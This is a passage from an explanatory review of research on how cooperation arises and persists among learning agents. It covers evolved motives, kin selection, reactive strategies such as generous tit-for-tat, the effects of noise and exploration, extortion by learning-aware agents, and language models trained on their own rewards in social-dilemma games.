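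Agents trained selfishly ended up defecting against each other. Agents trained with uncertain loyalties cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity never developed when teammates shared rewards equally and everyone knew who was on which team.

In a game with three agents, the trained agents also responded to how a stranger had treated others, but the effect was far from perfect. Even in some of the better runs, agents cooperated only up to 60% more often with a partner they had reason to trust than with a known defector.

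By the time of the test, the agents still had their habits but no longer had any concern for others. Their partners responded to their gifts, so the gifts had become repaid production. The agents also withheld gifts from defectors, which partly answers the objection about exploitation. But they learned these habits under shared rewards, and the tests don't show whether the habits would survive long training on selfish rewards alone.

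### Motives that evolve

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) evolved agents' motives instead of designing them, using the games Clean Up and Harvest. Each agent learned its behaviour within its lifetime, while a small neural network gave it an extra reward based on all the players' recent rewards. This reward network changed only by mutation and selection. The researchers kept a population of 50 agents and drew five for each game.

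They compared several ways of matching agents and selecting motives. The results in Clean Up were these:

| Reward network | Matching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random or sorted | almost no reward |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's payoff | Random | almost no reward |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's payoff | Sorted by recent cleaning | high reward |
| One for all five players, selected on the group's payoff | Random | high reward |

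The second row is an example of the objection. When caring and selfish agents mixed freely, selfish motives evolved. Sorting agents so that cleaners played with other cleaners raises m, and motives that supported cleaning could then survive. Sorting didn't help agents that had no reward network, so agents needed both the motive and the sorting.

In the last row, all five players had the same reward network, and its success depended on what the whole group earned. These groups did as well as groups with hand-designed inequity aversion. The network that evolved for Clean Up was simple, and in effect it rewarded each agent when other agents received rewards.

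This supports the claim that selection among groups can keep a caring motive in place, but the conditions were favourable. Everyone in a game had the same motive (m = 1 in the terms used above), so a selfish motive never competed against a caring one inside a group. In nature or in a market, a selfish newcomer could join a caring group and earn more than its members. Wang and colleagues also assumed that every agent could see the others' rewards accurately.

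### Feeding the young

Relatives provide another way to raise m. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents on a grid with plants to eat. Agents used energy to live and move, and died when they ran out. Those with enough energy could produce one offspring at a time, each with a slightly altered copy of the parent's neural network. An agent could also feed a neighbour, which transferred one plant's worth of energy and brought the feeder nothing.

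These agents had no reward function and didn't learn during their lives. Any change in behaviour came from which agents survived and reproduced. The motive is therefore a tendency built into the network, and we can call it caring only on the basis of its effects.

Parent and offspring were nearly identical, so by Hamilton's rule feeding should spread when the food is worth more to the offspring than to the parent. Each feeding transfers a fixed amount of energy, but that energy can matter much more to a starving infant than to a well-fed adult. Taylor-Davies and colleagues varied this difference by making it harder for infants to move, eat or get energy from food.

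Agents fed others more when infants gained more from it, and they also gave more of the food to their own offspring. The estimated benefit explained about a quarter of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding, leaving most of the variation between runs unexplained. The estimate compares the lifespans of infants that got food from others with those of infants that didn't. It may be too high, because an infant that lives longer also has more chances to be fed.

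The researchers then removed each of two things that could direct food to relatives. The link between benefit and feeding weakened when agents could no longer recognise their own offspring, and weakened considerably more when offspring appeared at random places on the grid instead of next to their parents. Staying close to relatives thus mattered more than recognising them. A parent that feeds whoever is nearby will mostly feed its own young if they are born beside it, and agents that don't share the tendency get little of the food.

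More recent work applies these ideas to agents that also learn. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey and predators evolve the rewards they learn from, including rewards for seeing other animals. Strongly positive social rewards evolved in some runs, and in one run two families of prey with different rewards coexisted. However, a reward for being near others does not by itself give an agent a reason to provide them with anything.

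*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a more direct link, rewarding an agent for as long as its relatives live, in proportion to their genetic similarity to it. In one version, each distinct genotype counts once, however many agents carry it, so an agent would gain nothing by saving one of two identical relatives while the other was safe. In another, every living relative counts, so the agent would have a reason to save both. The paper leaves testing these rewards to future experiments.

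## Whether production lasts while agents keep learning

An agent whose reward includes the welfare of others will keep producing as long as that reward stays the same. Production is less secure when agents produce because others repay them, since the repayment depends on partners who are still learning. Such a group can cooperate for a long time and then stop, even if the rules of the game don't change.

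### Four kinds of stability

Researchers use "stable" in at least four ways, and a behaviour can be stable in one way without being stable in another.

| Kind of stability | Requirement | An example that meets it | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | No agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone | Everyone gives when giving is free | Return after a disturbance, since reward does nothing to restore giving once agents drift away from it |
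| Return after a disturbance | Learning brings agents back after a small change | The false equilibrium in the one-shot donation game | Equilibrium, since either agent would earn more by defecting |
| Resistance to newcomers | A rare agent with a different strategy does not spread | Mutual defection in a stag hunt | A large long-run share, if learners leave defection more easily than they leave cooperation |
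| Large long-run share | Agents spend most of their time there despite continuing noise | Cooperation kept up by a changing mix of strategies | Resistance to newcomers, since each strategy in turn gives way to another |

An evolutionarily stable strategy keeps out every newcomer. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, use a weaker condition called evolutionary robustness, which requires only that selection doesn't favour any newcomer. They prefer it because many strategies behave identically towards each other, so one can replace another by chance, as when unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players.

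The best-response test used earlier for repeated partners and shared resources is about whether production recovers after a disturbance. It compares actions in every situation an agent might face, while tests of resistance to newcomers compare the total payoffs of whole strategies.

### When a partner makes cooperation worthwhile

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, study learning agents that use reactive strategies in a repeated donation game. A reactive strategy is a pair of probabilities (p, q). The agent cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated in the last round, and with probability q if its partner defected. Wolfe and Plotkin call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. Always cooperating (ALLC) is (1, 1), always defecting (ALLD) is (0, 0) and tit-for-tat (TFT) is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) always returns cooperation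 and sometimes forgives a defection.

The difference p − q measures how strongly an agent responds to its partner. It is 1 for TFT and 0 for both ALLC and ALLD, which behave the same way whatever the partner does.

Suppose an agent cooperates in a fraction x of rounds over a long game. A partner with strategy (p, q) will then cooperate in a fraction q + (p − q)x of rounds, so the agent's average payoff per round is

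b[q + (p − q)x] − cx

If the agent cooperates more, its payoff changes by b(p − q) − c for each unit of extra cooperation. It therefore gains by cooperating more only when

p − q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the partner's responsiveness has to exceed one third. A partner that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection has a responsiveness of 0.5, so for each unit of cooperation the agent gives up 1 and gets back 1.5. If the partner instead cooperates 70% of the time after defection, its responsiveness is 0.2 and the agent gets back only 0.6, so an agent playing against this more forgiving partner will learn to defect.

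The discount factor γ doesn't appear in this condition because each agent's objective is its average payoff over an endless game, which is like having γ close to 1.

### Equal and varied learning rates

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 of these learners with c/b = 1/2. Each agent started with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. At every step, each agent played against the whole population, calculated which small change to p and q would raise its average payoff fastest, and made that change. All the agents updated at the same time, and none tried to predict how others would learn.

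In one population, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average. The agents with equal rates all ended up always defecting (ALLD), with payoffs near zero. Those with varied rates approached generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and earned almost as much as they would have from full cooperation.

Both populations start with random strategies, so partners are on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Agents therefore gain nothing by cooperating, and all of them start to lower both p and q. The fast learners soon lose their forgiveness and much of their reciprocity.

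Slow learners have hardly changed by then, and they keep learning in a population that mostly defects. An agent that rarely sees a partner cooperate rarely uses its reciprocity, p, so learning hardly changes p. Against pure defectors, forgiveness, q, falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with high reciprocity therefore loses its forgiveness but keeps nearly all its reciprocity, which leaves it close to tit-for-tat (TFT).

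Every agent now has the lowest possible q, and for a while only p changes. Wolfe and Plotkin call this the transient unforgiving state. The population with equal rates enters this state with higher average reciprocity, but the population with varied rates has a higher maximum reciprocity.

The most reciprocal agents matter because two of them can cooperate for a long time once one cooperates by accident. Under Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, if an agent has p = 0.9, a partner with p = 0.9 raises its reciprocity about 42 times as strongly as a partner that always defects (ALLD) lowers it. For an ALLD agent, the ratio is only about 1.5. The most reciprocal agents can therefore become more cooperative while the defectors around them still have no reason to change.

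Wolfe and Plotkin changed the agents' learning rates at this stage to test whether it settles the outcome. A population that arrived with varied rates went on to GTFT even when every agent received the same, sufficiently low rate, while one that arrived with equal rates ended at ALLD even when its agents received varied ones. Varied rates therefore matter here mainly because they preserve some high reciprocity through the initial collapse, and they can't create it in a population that has none.

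In the third stage, enough partners respond strongly that cooperating benefits an agent, and agents become more forgiving as well as more reciprocal. Agents near tit-for-tat change their strategies first. By step 5,800, every agent had the highest possible p, and q averaged 0.41.

The agents then slowly approached GTFT, where q is about 1 − c/b, or 1/2 in this simulation. A GTFT player's responsiveness is exactly c/b, so its partner earns the same whatever it does. For example, with b = 3 and c = 1, q would be 2/3. A partner that always cooperates would earn 3 − 1 = 2 per round, and one that always defects would receive 3 in two thirds of rounds, which also averages 2.

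GTFT is closer to high trust than TFT is because it needs less checking. With these payoffs, an agent could play GTFT by checking and copying its partner's last move in one round out of three, and cooperating without checking in the other two. If it checked any less often, its partner would gain by defecting.

### Recovery after a disturbance

A population of GTFT players is an equilibrium because no agent gains by changing its strategy. But no agent loses by changing either, so a small disturbance can start a collapse in cooperation. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, responsiveness falls below c/b, and every agent then gains by cooperating less.

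Wolfe and Plotkin raised q by one millionth for every agent in a GTFT population of 250. When the agents had equal learning rates, they left GTFT and lost all their forgiveness, after which they were certain to end at ALLD. When their learning rates varied, they also left GTFT but later returned because, as in the main simulation, slow learners kept enough reciprocity to restart cooperation.

Wolfe and Plotkin then ran 500 trials for each kind of population. In each trial, they moved a random share of the agents away from GTFT by up to 0.01 in random directions. All agents with varied rates regained the highest reciprocity in every trial, while no agents with equal rates did so in any trial. These were small, single disturbances to agents that all continued to learn, so the trials didn't test how the population would cope with an agent that never stops exploiting others.

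### What Wolfe and Plotkin prove

Wolfe and Plotkin prove parts of this account and rely on simulation for the rest. Their proofs cover three points:

- **The unforgiving state.** They give one condition on the agents' reciprocity that guarantees ALLD, and another that guarantees TFT as long as nobody regains any forgiveness. In a population of only full reciprocators and pure defectors, with b = 3 and c = 1, the condition for TFT requires more than a fifth to be reciprocators.
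- **The resting point.** Once every agent has the highest p, forgiveness can come to rest only if everyone plays GTFT.
- **The failure to recover.** Suppose agents with equal learning rates all move from GTFT to the same strategy with a responsiveness below c/b. If their learning rate is small enough, they can never return.

The evidence that cooperation rises under varied rates comes from simulation. The simulated agents began to regain forgiveness before they met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the proof doesn't cover their behavior. There is also no proof that populations with varied rates recover from disturbances.

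Even the finding that agents eventually approach GTFT is partly an estimate. After 25,000 steps, one of the 2,500 agents was still exploiting the others, cooperating only 68% of the time after its partner cooperated. Wolfe and Plotkin continued the simulation with 125 representative agents and learning rates 100 times as high. After ten billion more updates, the agents were very close to GTFT but had not reached it.

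The main result holds for more than one choice of payoffs and population size. Cooperation became more common as b grew relative to c. More variation in learning rates allowed cooperation at lower values of b/c, though at some low values no amount of variation was enough. Outcomes were mixed among 10 agents but almost completely predictable among 1,000.

The agents in all these simulations knew exactly how a small change would affect their average payoff against everyone. Real learners have to estimate this from experience, which makes their updates noisy.

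### How noise helps learners leave defection

Noise can partly substitute for varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added random changes to each update, a population with equal learning rates also ended up near GTFT. But noise didn't help pairs that learned only from each other. Of 1,000 such pairs, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation, and the rest stayed near full cooperation.

Q-learning is naturally noisy because agents average a limited number of experiences, the batch size B, before each update. Geng and colleagues show that random fluctuations in the scores shrink in proportion to 1/√B. A larger batch reduces the effect of any one lucky reward on a score.

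They analysed the effect in a one-shot stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 4 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one agent cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 2. For two Q-learners that share the same scores, the rate at which they leave either equilibrium depends mainly on

exp[−(B/α) × (gap/spread)²]

The gap is how much better the current action is than the alternative. The spread is the difference between the alternative's two possible rewards, which depend on what the partner does.

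| Agents now | Gap | Spread | (Gap/spread)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1/16 |
| Cooperate | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 |

Defecting agents need only a little luck to start cooperating, because cooperating lowers their average reward by just 1 and occasionally brings a reward of 4. Cooperating agents would need much more luck to start defecting. At α = 0.1, the factor for leaving defection is about 1 in 22,000 with a batch of 16 and 1 in 490 million with a batch of 32. The formula assumes rare exploration and fairly large batches, so these numbers illustrate how quickly leaving defection becomes rare as batches grow, but they don't predict exact waiting times.

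The rates at which agents leave defection and cooperation determine the long-run share of time they spend cooperating. If agents stay in defection for 1,000 updates on average and in cooperation for 9,000, they will spend 90% of their time cooperating. Geng and colleagues show that when exploration is rare and cooperation is risk-dominant, agents leave defection faster than they leave cooperation.

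Noise can also favour defection. If a lone cooperator got −10 and a lone defector got 3.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, the squared ratio would be about 0.62 for leaving defection and 0.04 for leaving cooperation. The same formula would then predict that agents spend most of their time defecting.

The formula applies to the stag hunt but not to the one-shot donation game, which has no cooperative equilibrium to escape to. There is some evidence that noise also helps in repeated games. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) varied the batch size from a single experience to the limit in which chance averages out. Fluctuations from small batches made learners much more likely to reach the cooperative WSLS equilibrium. This result comes from simulations with one example set of parameters, and the paper does not develop a full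 theory of the noisy process.

Noise can help start cooperation, but too much can undermine it. The review by Zheng and colleagues describes simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two Q-learners cooperated at a high rate only when the learning rate α was small and the discount factor γ was large, as in the trust game. With a large α, the learners became too unpredictable to each other for coordination to last, and they defected. A larger α makes it easier to leave both defection and cooperation.

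### Exploration as a stabiliser

In several of the earlier experiments, exploration made cooperation harder to keep because agents defected by accident. But exploration can also help cooperation by stopping agents from becoming too committed to defection. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies actor-critic learners that receive a bonus, of strength η, for keeping their choices varied.

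Let z be the logarithm of an agent's probability of cooperating divided by its probability of defecting, so that z is negative if the agent usually defects. If D is how much more the agent expects to earn by cooperating than by defecting, learning changes z at the rate

D − ηz

Without exploration, η is 0 and the agent adds up every past advantage of an action. An agent that has defected for a long time can prefer defection so strongly that the preference takes equally long to undo. With exploration, old preferences fade and z settles at D/η, so the agent can keep a strong preference only while the preferred action remains much better.

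Geng and colleagues tested this with two agents that share an environment. In the good state, they play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Any defection moves them to a bad state where both earn nothing, and each round there has a 5% chance of returning them to the good state, whatever they do. At γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable if the agents don't explore.

When both agents nearly always defect, cooperating is worth about 1 less than defecting, because the partner's defection will ruin the environment anyway. We can use the equations to see what happens at different exploration strengths:

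- At η = 0.5, the agents can settle at about 13% cooperation in the good state. They seldom cooperate at the same time, so neither has much reason to protect the environment.
- At η = 1.5, a disadvantage of 1 is too small to keep cooperation below about 34%. The agents then cooperate together often enough to make the good state worth keeping, which reduces the disadvantage and leads them to cooperate more. Once both cooperate about half the time, cooperating becomes the better action.
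- At η = 5.5, the bonus for variety also prevents a strong preference for cooperation, and the agents cooperate only about half the time.

Geng and colleagues' simulations of the equations show the same pattern. At η = 0.5, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, every starting policy that gave both actions a nonzero probability did. At this higher setting, cooperation can therefore recover from a complete breakdown as well as from a small disturbance.

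This effect depends on exploration weakening old preferences and on an environment that rewards agents for cooperating together. It doesn't depend on lucky discoveries, since the equations average out chance. In the one-shot donation game, where D is always −1, the same bonus would make agents cooperate some of the time but never make cooperation the better choice.

Exploration can also determine whether learning settles. Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration, these learners can't settle stably on any outcome in which every action has some chance of being chosen. The proof doesn't rule out settling on pure cooperation or pure defection. In a version of Matching Pennies, where one agent wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, far-sighted agents changed their policies chaotically without exploration but settled with a small amount of it.

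### Cycles among strategies

Agents may also never settle on a strategy, but production can still last if the strategies they pass through are mostly cooperative. In another simulation of the repeated donation game, with b = 5 and c = 1, Geng and colleagues gave agents 100 reactive strategies to choose from. Each agent learned how often to use each strategy, rather than when to cooperate.

The agents began by choosing at random. The most common strategy was first always defect, then tit-for-tat, then a version of generous tit-for-tat that forgives 24% of defections. After that, it kept changing among generous tit-for-tat, always cooperate and anti-tit-for-tat, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout this cycle.

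The payoffs help explain why generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) gives way to unconditional cooperation (ALLC). These agents defect by accident about 1% of the time, and GTFT players sometimes retaliate, so two GTFT players average 3.84 per round. An agent playing ALLC against GTFT averages 3.92 because it ends the retaliation sooner. Once ALLC is common, anti-tit-for-tat can exploit it and earn about 4.9. Two anti-tit-for-tat players would cooperate only about half the time, so the high overall cooperation rate implies that this strategy never accounted for most of the agents' play.

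Cooperation can also rise and collapse in cycles. Wolfe and Plotkin describe earlier models in which agents copy successful neighbours and occasionally try a new strategy at random. Tit-for-tat displaces defectors, then more generous strategies displace tit-for-tat, and eventually unconditional cooperators become common. Defectors exploit them, cooperation collapses, and the cycle starts again.

Wolfe and Plotkin say their result differs from these cycles because their learners make small improvements to a continuous strategy, while the imitators copy from a short list. But cooperation remained high in Geng and colleagues' simulation, even though its learners also chose from a list and their learning follows equations much like those for imitation. The strategies on the list may therefore matter as much as the learning method. The earlier models that Wolfe and Plotkin contrast with their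 own offered only ALLD, TFT and ALLC, with no generous version of TFT.

### When the payoffs change too

So far the payoffs have stayed fixed while behaviour changed, but Stewart and Plotkin let both change. Their populations of 100 agents played a repeated donation game that started with b = 3 and c = 1. An agent's strategy could depend on both players' last moves, and agents tended to copy those with higher payoffs. While only strategies changed, cooperation became common.

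Stewart and Plotkin then introduced mutations that changed an agent's payoffs. A mutation that increased what an agent gained when its partner cooperated (b) also increased what the agent lost by cooperating itself (c). In the main simulations, b rose by 1.25 for every increase of 1 in c.

Among cooperators, an agent benefits from such a mutation because b − c goes up. The mutation spreads, and later ones raise b and c further. But b/c goes down, so defecting becomes more tempting relative to the reward for cooperating. We can follow this change with Stewart and Plotkin's formulas for evolutionary robustness. The last two columns of the table show how many of the strategies that cooperate with their own kind are robust, and the same for those that defect against their own kind.

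| c | b | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Robust cooperating strategies | Robust defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 18% | 32% |

At the starting payoffs, a cooperating strategy is much more likely to resist newcomers than a defecting one. When c reaches 5, the two are about equally likely to resist them, and at higher values the defecting strategy is more likely to. In the simulations, defection took over even though the payoff for mutual cooperation was higher than ever. The average payoff often fell below its starting level.

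Each step towards collapse benefited the agent that took it, so a test of stability at fixed payoffs would not have revealed the risk. The collapse also occurred under weaker selection, with smaller changes to strategies, and when payoffs changed more rarely than strategies did. Stewart and Plotkin's simulations modelled copying and did not include agents that learn from their own rewards.

In another version, further mutations let an agent that cooperated with a defector recover part of the benefit it had given away. After cooperation collapsed, these mutations spread until an agent facing a defector did better by cooperating than by also defecting, a situation called a snowdrift game. Most populations then adopted strategies that alternate between cooperating and defecting, so some production returned.

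The collapse depends on how the benefit b and the cost c are linked. Cooperation remained stable when mutations raised b and left c unchanged. It became more common when b rose by less than c. In that case, a mutation that lowers both values increases both b − c and b/c. For example, if b rose by 0.5 for every increase of 1 in c, halving c from 1 to 0.5 would lower b from 3 to 2.75. Each player's payoff from mutual cooperation would rise from 2 to 2.25, and b/c would rise from 3 to 5.5, which would make cooperation more stable.

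## Whether production survives exploiters

In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, cooperation collapsed because the payoffs changed. It can also collapse under fixed payoffs when exploiters are about. An exploiter is an agent that takes what others produce and gives less than they do. We can test a group against three kinds of exploiter, each with more freedom than the one before:

- **A fixed defector** never produces, whatever happens to it. The group passes if its members go on producing for one another and lose little to the defector.
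- **A trained exploiter** learns from its own reward and will do whatever pays. The group passes if producing turns out to pay the exploiter best.
- **An owner** is a person or company that decides which learning algorithm to send into the group. The group passes if no owner could gain by sending a different one.

The gossiping language models and the agents with a built-in trust value, both described earlier, faced exploiters that followed fixed rules. A group that withstands such exploiters may still fail against one that learns.

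### How a defector gets in

Suppose a large group plays the repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each pair meets for 10 rounds. A share y of the agents play tit-for-tat (TFT) and the rest always cooperate (ALLC). They all cooperate in every round, so each earns 20 per game. A rare defector takes 3 in every round from an ALLC partner, or 30 in total, but only 3 in total from a TFT partner. On average it earns

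30(1 − y) + 3y

The defector earns more than 20 only when y, the share of the group playing TFT, is below 10/27, or about 0.37. If half the group plays TFT, the defector earns 16.5 and does worse than everyone else. If only a fifth does, it earns 24.6 and does better.

Without defectors, ALLC players earn as much as TFT players, so the share of TFT players can drift from 0.6 to 0.3 by chance. An observer wouldn't notice, because everyone still cooperates in every round, but the group is no longer protected against defectors. When the TFT share is below 0.37, defecting would earn more than cooperating, both for a newcomer and for any existing member that learns from its own reward.

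Longer relationships hardly help keep out defectors. With n rounds, the threshold share of retaliators is n/[3(n − 1)], which never falls below one third (c/b in general). A group in which fewer than a third of the agents retaliate is therefore vulnerable to defectors however long its members play together.

Defectors also make retaliation worthwhile again. Over 10 rounds against a defector, an ALLC player loses 10 and a TFT player loses only 1, so if 5% of partners defect, TFT players earn 0.45 more per game than ALLC players. A few defectors can therefore stop the drift toward ALLC that can happen when everyone cooperates. Even if defectors invade successfully, they may not last, because once the ALLC players have gone, TFT players earn more than defectors as long as the share of TFT players is above the threshold of 1/18 worked out earlier.

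### Fixed defectors

Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, work out how forgiving an agent can be without tempting others to defect. They call a strategy a partner if it never defects first and no opponent can do better against it than by always cooperating. With one round of memory, the most forgiving partner in a long donation game is generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which forgives two thirds of defections in our earlier example. A partner that counts defections over the last two rounds can cooperate with probability at most 5/6 after one defection and 2/3 after two. In their evolutionary simulations, selection strongly favoured partners.

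A partner strategy only removes the gain from defecting, so it doesn't deter an opponent that defects whether or not it gains. A generous tit-for-tat player that meets such an opponent loses about 2/3 per round for as long as the game lasts. Over 10 rounds it loses 7 on average, compared with 1 for a tit-for-tat player. Forgiveness that works well with learners can therefore lead to large losses against an opponent that never learns, unless the agent can become less forgiving or leave.

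In *Selfish Algorithm and Emergence of Collective Intelligence* (2020), Mahmoodi, West and Gonzalez tested what happens when learners can leave a partner. Twenty agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs. After each game, an agent compared its payoff with its previous one and strengthened or weakened the tendency it had just acted on. The previous payoff usually came from a game with a different partner. Each agent kept a separate tendency to cooperate with each partner. In some versions, it could also learn to adopt its partner's decision, which the researchers call trust, or learn whom to play with. Once the agents had learned to cooperate, the researchers turned ten of them into permanent defectors.

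The next measure was the chance that an encounter would be mutual cooperation between two of the ten remaining learners. For agents that could not choose their partners or use trust, it rose from about 0.1 to about 0.25. With random pairing, only 24% of encounters are between two of the ten learners, so they must eventually have cooperated nearly every time they met. Agents that could choose their partners reached about 0.85, and about 0.95 if they also had the trust mechanism, because they learned to avoid the defectors. Their cooperation dropped rapidly only when defectors made up more than about 60% of the group. Trust without partner choice gave no lasting advantage once defectors exceeded 40%.

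The payoffs made this an easy test. A cooperator that met a defector got 0, the same as for mutual defection, so it lost nothing by producing for a defector. In the donation game, it would have lost c each time. Agents also can't always choose their partners. In Clean Up, an agent that cleans the river can't choose who picks the apples.

### Extortion

An exploiter can produce just enough to keep its partner producing more, which game theorists call extortion. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines an extortion strategy as one that guarantees an agent a surplus larger than its partner's by a fixed percentage, where the surplus is what an agent earns above the payoff from mutual defection.

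Suppose an agent cooperates half the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in x/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, their average payoffs per round are:

- partner: 3(x/2) − x = 0.5x
- extortioner: 3x − x/2 = 2.5x

The extortioner always gets five times as much as its partner. A partner that learns only from its own reward gains 0.5 for each unit of cooperation, so it learns to cooperate in every round. It then gives away 3 per round and gets back 1.5.

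Such a learner is open to extortion because it adjusts its behaviour based only on how that behaviour changes its own payoff. It doesn't account for the extortioner's larger share, or for the possibility that the extortioner, if it is also learning, would offer more to a partner that refused. Since 0.5 is better than the 0 from mutual defection, the learner has no incentive to refuse.

Extortioners do badly against each other. If two agents each return only half of the other's cooperation, cooperation dies out and both earn 0. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often, which is why *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* concludes that evolution can't end in extortion, although extortion can help cooperation get started.

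People are harder to extort than simple learners. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, though both groups would have earned the most by cooperating in every round. People cooperated about 31% of the time at first. By the end, this had risen to 85% against the generous program but only 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer. Those who didn't know had apparently held back against the extortionate program because they thought another person was offering them an unfair deal, rather than because they had failed to learn that cooperating earned more.

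### When extortioners meet

Extortion can also be learned. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) compares naive learners, which treat each game separately, with "learning-aware" ones. A learning-aware agent plays many games in a row with the same learner, and its training takes into account how its present actions affect that learner's later behavior.

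In a repeated donation game where a player can give up 1 point to give the other 2, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones, even when the extortioners began by always defecting. When two trained extortioners learned against each other, they became cooperative. Each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and neither was a naive learner that the other could easily exploit.

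Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Without naive learners to observe, they had no evidence that their behaviour could change what others learned. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which agents trained with varied partners learned to adapt to a partner within a single episode. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion then led them to cooperate.

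Agents trained with LOLA, the earlier method that anticipates how a partner will learn, cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, both tried to extort each other and earned little. Meulemans and colleagues explain that LOLA models the partner as a naive learner at every step, so the model becomes less accurate the further ahead it looks.

In another experiment, agents played a two-player version of Clean Up in which they could briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning and less of the freezing. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. The river was also cleaner than under those methods, and the two agents' cleaning times differed less.

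### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models start with cooperative habits from their earlier training, which might protect them from learning to defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this by training models further on their own rewards in three two-player games:

- The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the game's name removed and the actions labelled A and B.
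- Split No-Comm, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both can see the values. They state their claims at the same time, and if they claim more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.
- Trust-and-Split, in which they divide ten coins. Each agent has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They exchange messages before making their claims, and see each other's hands and claims afterwards.

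Trust-and-Split has the structure of a donation game. If both agents claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing instead, it gives up 5 and the other gains 50. Over many rounds each agent wins about half the time, so the favour can be returned.

The researchers first used a standard policy-gradient method in which each model played against itself and learned only from its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs started above those of greedy play and then declined. In the other two games, Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma models became greedy without improving first. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their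 hands and then claimed every coin.

### Rewarding reciprocity in training

Piche and colleagues then adapted a learning-aware method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected. Ordinary policy-gradient learning strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

A₁ + βγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

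Here A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the weight of the extra term. Suppose that giving has an advantage of −1 for the giver and 3 for its partner, and that βγ is 0.5. If the giver has recently done well and its past advantages sum to 1, the total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so learning strengthens giving. If they sum to −1, the total is −2.5 and learning weakens it. The agent learns to help its partner when it has recently done well and to withhold help when it hasn't. Training requires the other agent's rewards, but running the trained model doesn't.

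The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, eight times in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the aligned agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to defectors. The average payoffs per round in the other two games were these, the first-named agent's first:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
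| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Aligned with aligned | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Aligned with cooperative | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Aligned with greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

When a greedy agent meets an aligned one, it earns slightly more than its partner but far less than it would by behaving like an aligned agent. Greed does increase an agent's earnings against unconditional cooperators, though only slightly in Trust-and-Split. Two cooperators earned 49.9 each in that game. By taking everything from a cooperator, a greedy agent earned less than 1 more than that, while its partner earned over 32 less.

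The aligned agents also mildly exploit partners that never retaliate. With unconditional cooperators in Split No-Comm, they took 134 and left 103.

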